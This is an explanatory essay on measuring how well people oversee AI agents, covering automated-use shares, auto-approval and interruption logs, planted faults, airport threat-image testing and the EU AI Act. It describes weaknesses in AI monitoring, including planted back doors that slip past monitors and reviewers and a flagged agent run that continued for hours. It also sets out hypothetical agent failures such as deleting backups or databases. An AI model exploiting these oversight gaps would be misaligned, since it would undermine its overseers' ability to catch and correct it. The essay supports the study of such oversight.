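
If 55% of coding conversations and 40% of writing conversations worldwide were automated, a country whose conversations were half coding and half writing would have an expected automated share of 47.5%. If its actual share were 55%, its mix of tasks would not explain the remaining 7.5 points.

The researchers then compared these unexplained differences with the part of each country's usage score that its tasks did not explain. Each additional point of usage was associated with an automated share about three points lower, and this relationship accounted for 39% of the remaining variation between countries. In January 2026, Anthropic again found less automated use in countries with higher overall usage and income, but found no significant relationship among US states.

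This rules out a simple explanation based on the broad mix of tasks, but it doesn't show that people in poorer countries are worse at supervising AI. Appel and colleagues speculated about culture, economic conditions and the habits of early adopters, and the later finding about experienced users makes the last less likely. Cost might also matter, because someone on a free plan with limited messages has a reason to ask for everything at once. That person might check the result thoroughly, because asking for a revision would use another message.

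If Claude became more popular in countries where people already delegate more, the worldwide automated share would rise even if the automated share within each country stayed constant. To remove this effect, analysts would have to hold each country's weight constant as well as adjust for tasks.

### A more informative comparison

A rise in the automated share would be much more informative if the users, tasks, product, default settings and the model that labels the conversations all stayed the same. Suppose a group of lawyers used chat to summarise similar contracts in January and December, and their automated share rose from 30% to 50%. New users, holidays and the migration of coding could not explain that rise, so the lawyers would have changed how they worked.

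If the automated share rises among the same lawyers, they might still have good reasons. Claude could have become better at summarising contracts, making each inspection less worthwhile, or the lawyers could have started comparing its summaries with the originals in another program. But the rise would at least be a real change in delegation, which is the first step in inferring weaker oversight from usage logs.

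Anthropic already has much of what it needs for this comparison. For its survey, it sampled up to 20 sessions from each respondent between mid-May and early June 2026, and it could sample the same people again a year later. Twenty sessions are too few to judge one person, because chance would typically move an automated share of 45% by about 11 points. Averaged over 1,000 people, that error falls to about a third of a point. Analysts would also need to report how many people had stopped using Claude in the meantime, since people who delegate heavily might leave at a different rate from others.

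Keeping the product fixed excludes people like the accountant who moved half her work to an agent. Analysts would need to follow such people as a separate group and compare how they handled a task in chat with how they handle it with the agent. Wilmers and colleagues did something similar for productivity when they followed individual employees adopting new AI tools and found that the employees' output rose.

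## Measuring oversight directly and testing an early warning

Those lawyers' employer would know that they were delegating more, but not whether they were missing more errors. To find out, someone has to count the missed errors or find an indicator that rises and falls with their number.

A measure that gives useful early warning of weakening oversight has to change before harm happens and track the quality of oversight. It also has to give few false alarms and lead to a response that somebody can carry out.

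### How the automated share performs

The automated share is most likely to give timely warning of lost skills. Experienced staff can take years to forget their trade or leave, so even a figure published months late could be useful. Attention fades much faster. In Parasuraman's experiment, people whose computer failed at a constant rate had fallen behind the others by the second ten-minute block. By mid-November 2026, the latest published automated share for Claude.ai was nine months old. An employer could calculate its own share every day, but attention might still fade before the figure changed.

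To know how closely the share tracks oversight, researchers would have to compare it with detection rates for the same people. Little such evidence exists. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. The share is probably only loosely related to detection rates, since new users, products and default settings can all change the share while everyone's detection rate stays the same.

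False alarms are also a serious problem. Suppose a company has 100 teams, and oversight weakens in ten of them over a year. The automated share rises noticeably in eight of those ten, but also in 30 of the 90 healthy teams, perhaps because they got a better model. Only eight of the resulting 38 alarms, about one in five, are correct. Any warning sign has this problem when healthy teams greatly outnumber failing ones and often have harmless reasons to delegate more.

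Even after a correct alarm, the company would still have to find the cause before it knew what to do. Tired reviewers need breaks, people who have lost a skill need practice, and someone running eight agents at once may need to run four. A rise in the share is therefore at most a reason to test how well those teams catch errors.

### Letting agents run and interrupting them

Agent logs come closer to measuring oversight because they record when people step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning Claude acted without asking permission. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from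 when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise Claude. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, gives this reading some support. A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, and novices 4%. So the people who hand over the most work per instruction may also be the best at recovering when it goes wrong. However, Claude rated expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected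 it. Some people therefore counted as experts because they supervised well, which makes the link between expertise and recovery less surprising.

The rival explanation is that people who have watched hundreds of sessions go well become complacent and stop checking. More interruptions are only limited evidence against this, because some of them may simply replace refusals. Users who have turned off permission prompts can't refuse an action there, so they have to interrupt instead. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

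The two trends may come from different users. Suppose 40% of sessions run on auto-approval with nobody watching, and users interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have about the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is still 9%. Anthropic could check this by reporting how often users interrupt auto-approved sessions.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

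Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this to mean that staff needed to intervene less. That may well be right, but Anthropic also interpreted more interruptions by customers as a good sign, namely active monitoring. Since both a rise and a fall can be interpreted as good news, the count will not work as a warning on its own.

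### What a fall in interventions can mean

An intervention is justified if something has actually gone wrong. The number of justified interventions depends on how often the agent fails and how many of those failures people catch:

justified interventions = failures × detection rate

The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 is a drop of 39%. If every intervention was justified, at least two very different histories would produce it. The failure and detection figures here are invented:

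| | Failures per session | Detection rate | Interventions | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 9 | 60% | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| December, if Claude fails less | 5.5 | 60% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| December, if people notice less | 9 | 37% | 3.3 | 5.7 |

The logs would show 3.3 interventions in both versions of December. In one, people miss 39% fewer failures than in August, and in the other they miss 58% more.

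The doubled success rate favours the first version but doesn't prove it. Anthropic's post reports the doubling without the two rates, and the size of the fall in failures depends on them. If success on the hardest tasks rose from 40% to 80%, unsuccessful attempts fell by two-thirds, but if it rose from 10% to 20%, they fell by only a ninth. Claude also judged from each session whether the task had succeeded, so a failure that nobody noticed could count as a success, and worse oversight could make the success rate look better. Anthropic released better models during those months, and fewer failures probably explain a good part of the drop, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much.

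Users often intervene for reasons other than catching a failure. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by Claude Code users, it found that users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In another 17%, users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and in 14% they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. A faster model would reduce interruptions even if it made as many mistakes as before, and a model that asked more questions before going wrong would also reduce them.

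Other signs of trouble in the logs are ambiguous in the same way. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. This could mean that there was less broken code to fix or that people noticed less of it.

### Planting known faults

A company can measure oversight directly by planting a known number of harmless faults and counting how many of them staff catch. If staff caught 60% in both August and December, a drop in interventions between those months would suggest fewer failures. If they caught only 37% in December, their oversight would have weakened. Dividing the number of justified interventions by the detection rate also gives an estimate of real failures. With 5.4 justified interventions per session and a detection rate of 60%, there were about nine failures per session, provided that people notice real faults as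 easily as planted ones.

The estimate is only as good as the number of trials. If people catch a fraction p of n planted faults, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 13.6% detection rate among Anthropic's 1,053 testers has a margin of error of about two percentage points. With 50 trials, the margin would have been about ten points, so the true rate could have been anywhere between about 4% and 23%.

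A warning has to detect changes, which takes more trials. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 50%, a company would need about 385 planted faults in each period. A team of 20 who each met one every working day would reach that number in about a month. One person would need more than a year and a half. Planted faults can therefore give a monthly warning about a team, but not about an individual. The number needed is actually somewhat higher, because repeated trials on the same people are not fully independent.

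The faults should go wherever people are still supposed to check the agent's work. An automated check has replaced most permission prompts, so those places are now plans and finished code changes. Software should withdraw each fault before it can take effect. Some faults should also go into the agent's intermediate steps. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and a final report would not show that the agent had deleted a backup while writing it.

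In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026) propose that AI companies run such tests on themselves. The companies would measure the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They report that nobody has published a test of the human reviewers who work behind those monitors. By their account, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. Unless the filters in between favor transcripts with real flaws, a flagged flaw has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it tests AI companies' monitors, but the lack of published tests of human reviewers is a real gap.

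The share of planted faults that people catch depends heavily on how difficult the faults are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a defect that the visible checks missed. People found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, but success ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another. A company that happened to plant easier faults in December than in August would think its oversight had improved even if it had not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the general point that error detection depends on both the overseer's ability and how detectable the errors are. Drawing faults at random from the same large pool each time would keep the difficulty roughly constant.

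### Tests and trust

Telling users immediately which faults were tests should partly answer Bainbridge's objection that artificial failures destroy trust. But no one appears to have measured whether developers trust an agent less after a few months of such tests.

Tests could also make people take real faults less seriously. Suppose one command in 100 is a test and one in 10,000 is really dangerous. Then about 99% of the dangerous-looking commands a user sees are tests. The user may correctly refuse them all but assume that a real attempt to delete a database was another test, and never ask why the agent made it. The software should therefore show clearly when a refused command was real.

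Learning about missed faults may make people more careful. In Dissanayake's study, people resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they resolved 51% in the second, although practice may explain some of the gain. The effect of a single failure may be brief. People resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to space tests unpredictably, because a test soon after another could make oversight look better than it usually is.

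### What airports and airlines have learned

Airports have inserted fictitious weapons into X-ray images for years, so their records can show how well such a measure works. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more inserted images also caught more real items, with the odds of catching the item in a covert test rising by nearly 50% for each standard deviation increase in score.

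However, the screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the inserted images, some of which looked artificial. Buser and colleagues conclude that such scores are useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes over time, but that a score of 90% does not mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats. Comparisons of this kind are enough for an early warning, but a company deciding whether human review is safe enough for a live payment system needs to know the actual detection rate.

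Individual screeners' performance was hard to measure precisely here too. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners, took about 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Average scores had risen towards the maximum, so there was less difference between screeners to measure. Screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, which may have been too few to prevent recognition.

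Scores from inserted images can also show short-term changes in attention. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when they were busy. The first drop was only about 2%, too small for a company to detect with a few dozen trials.

European rules also require extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, so a low score leads to action without anyone having to decide what it means.

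Airlines use two other methods. In flight-data monitoring, they search the recordings of ordinary flights for events such as an approach flown too fast. This gives them many near misses to learn from instead of a few crashes. The recordings show what the aircraft did but not whether the pilots noticed, so they have some of the same weakness as agent logs. Airline pilots also take regular checks in a simulator, where an examiner introduces failures. This tests the pilots directly, but they know something will go wrong, and Casner's findings suggest that practising the same familiar failures does little to prepare them for others. Flying became safer over the decades in which airlines used these methods, but too much else changed for the accident record to show how much either contributed.

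### Cheaper measures

A company might measure how long people spend before approving something because this takes less effort than planting faults, but approval time is an imperfect measure of oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so it is partly a result of noticing it. Outside a laboratory, someone who takes ten minutes to approve a change may also have spent some of that time on something else.

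Very short approval times are more informative. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 20 words in five seconds, so anyone who approves a 400-line change that quickly has not read it. Counting the approvals that were too fast for reading would give a minimum estimate of how much goes unread, although it would miss people who look at the screen without thinking.

In the same study, cursor movement and typing speed did not distinguish people who resolved the defect from people who missed it, and eye movements did not do so reliably. People who resolved it did spend more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. In 34 of the 43 misses, people rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so a company that asked its reviewers whether they were confident would learn almost nothing about what they had missed.

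Edits to the output are ambiguous in the same way as interventions. If people correct fewer of an agent's drafts, the drafts may have improved, or people may be reading them less carefully.

Errors found later are more useful, because they are real failures that someone missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in AI-generated work, its severity, what kind of human review the work had, and how long the defect took to surface. A company can use these records to estimate its detection rate. If reviewers caught 60 defects and another 40 surfaced later, the estimate is 60%. If 20 more never surface, the true rate is 50%, so the estimate is an upper limit. Recent work also looks better than it should, because its defects have had less time to surface. A company should therefore count defects over the same period after each change, such as 90 days.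 With that period, the measure is at least three months late, so it is better for checking other warnings than for giving the first one.

Overseers also have to act on the faults they notice. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They suggest timing the whole process, from the agent's action to the fix. A sudden increase in that time would show that reviewers were overwhelmed. At 50 reviews a week, for example, a burst of 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear, though a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

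Of these methods, only periodic tests without AI measure skill directly. Skill appears to matter for catching hidden defects. In Dissanayake's study, Python beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Tests without AI are most useful alongside planted faults. If a team catches fewer planted faults but does as well as before on the tests, it probably has a problem with attention or workload. If both scores fall, the team may be losing skill and need practice.

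### When people have a reason to score well

A measure usually becomes less informative once people are rewarded or penalized for it. If a company told staff to keep their automated share below 40%, they could comply within a day by asking for two pointless revisions after each draft. Their use would then count as augmented instead of automated, even though nobody was checking more. Staff judged on how often they intervene would interrupt agents needlessly, and teams judged on errors found later would have less reason to look for them.

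Planted faults are harder to fake, but people can still game them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on scores that count only the inserted images they catch, and the system that Buser and colleagues studied could not supply a usable false alarm rate. A screener who rejected every bag would get a perfect score. Similarly, a developer who refused every command would catch every dangerous one but get no work done, so a company also has to count refusals of harmless commands.

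People can also learn what the tests look like. Airports limit this by replacing images and by running covert tests with real objects, which screeners can't recognise by a flaw in the picture. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommends pooling plenty of data and using a large, representative library of images before judging any screener. For an early warning, a company can avoid much of the pressure by reporting results by team and not using them to decide pay. The company still has its own reasons to want a good score, or a bad one if it sells an automated replacement for human review. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want independent assessors to examine what AI companies report.

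### Who could act

AI companies are in the best position to plant faults, because they control what users see. They can also change what people review and when the agent stops to ask. Employers know which work is risky, and they can give reviewers more time, limit how many agents each person runs, and arrange practice without AI. A result is most likely to lead to action if someone has decided in advance what to do when the detection rate falls below a given level.

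Regulators could require evidence that oversight works. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. Companies that supply such systems must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
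- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements correspond closely to noticing, understanding and correcting a failure, but the article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers succeed. A supplier might try to meet the requirement on automation bias by putting a warning in the manual, even though Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions did not prevent it. Testing how well overseers handle planted faults would give much better evidence of whether they can oversee a system effectively.

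According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines the term. An employer could use six months of logs to look for trends in interventions, but not to tell which of the two explanations for a fall was right.

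None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The rules mostly won't cover everyday use of a coding agent, because they classify systems as high-risk by their purpose, not by how much people delegate to them.

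Anthropic advises against rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes. It says regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so such rules would be inconvenient for it, but the 13.6% result from its testers supports the advice, since people could approve many actions with very little oversight. The result is also a reason not to take a company's word that its users are in a position to intervene. A regulator could let companies choose how people supervise agents and ask for the detection rate, the number of trials behind it, and the rate at which people refuse harmless actions.
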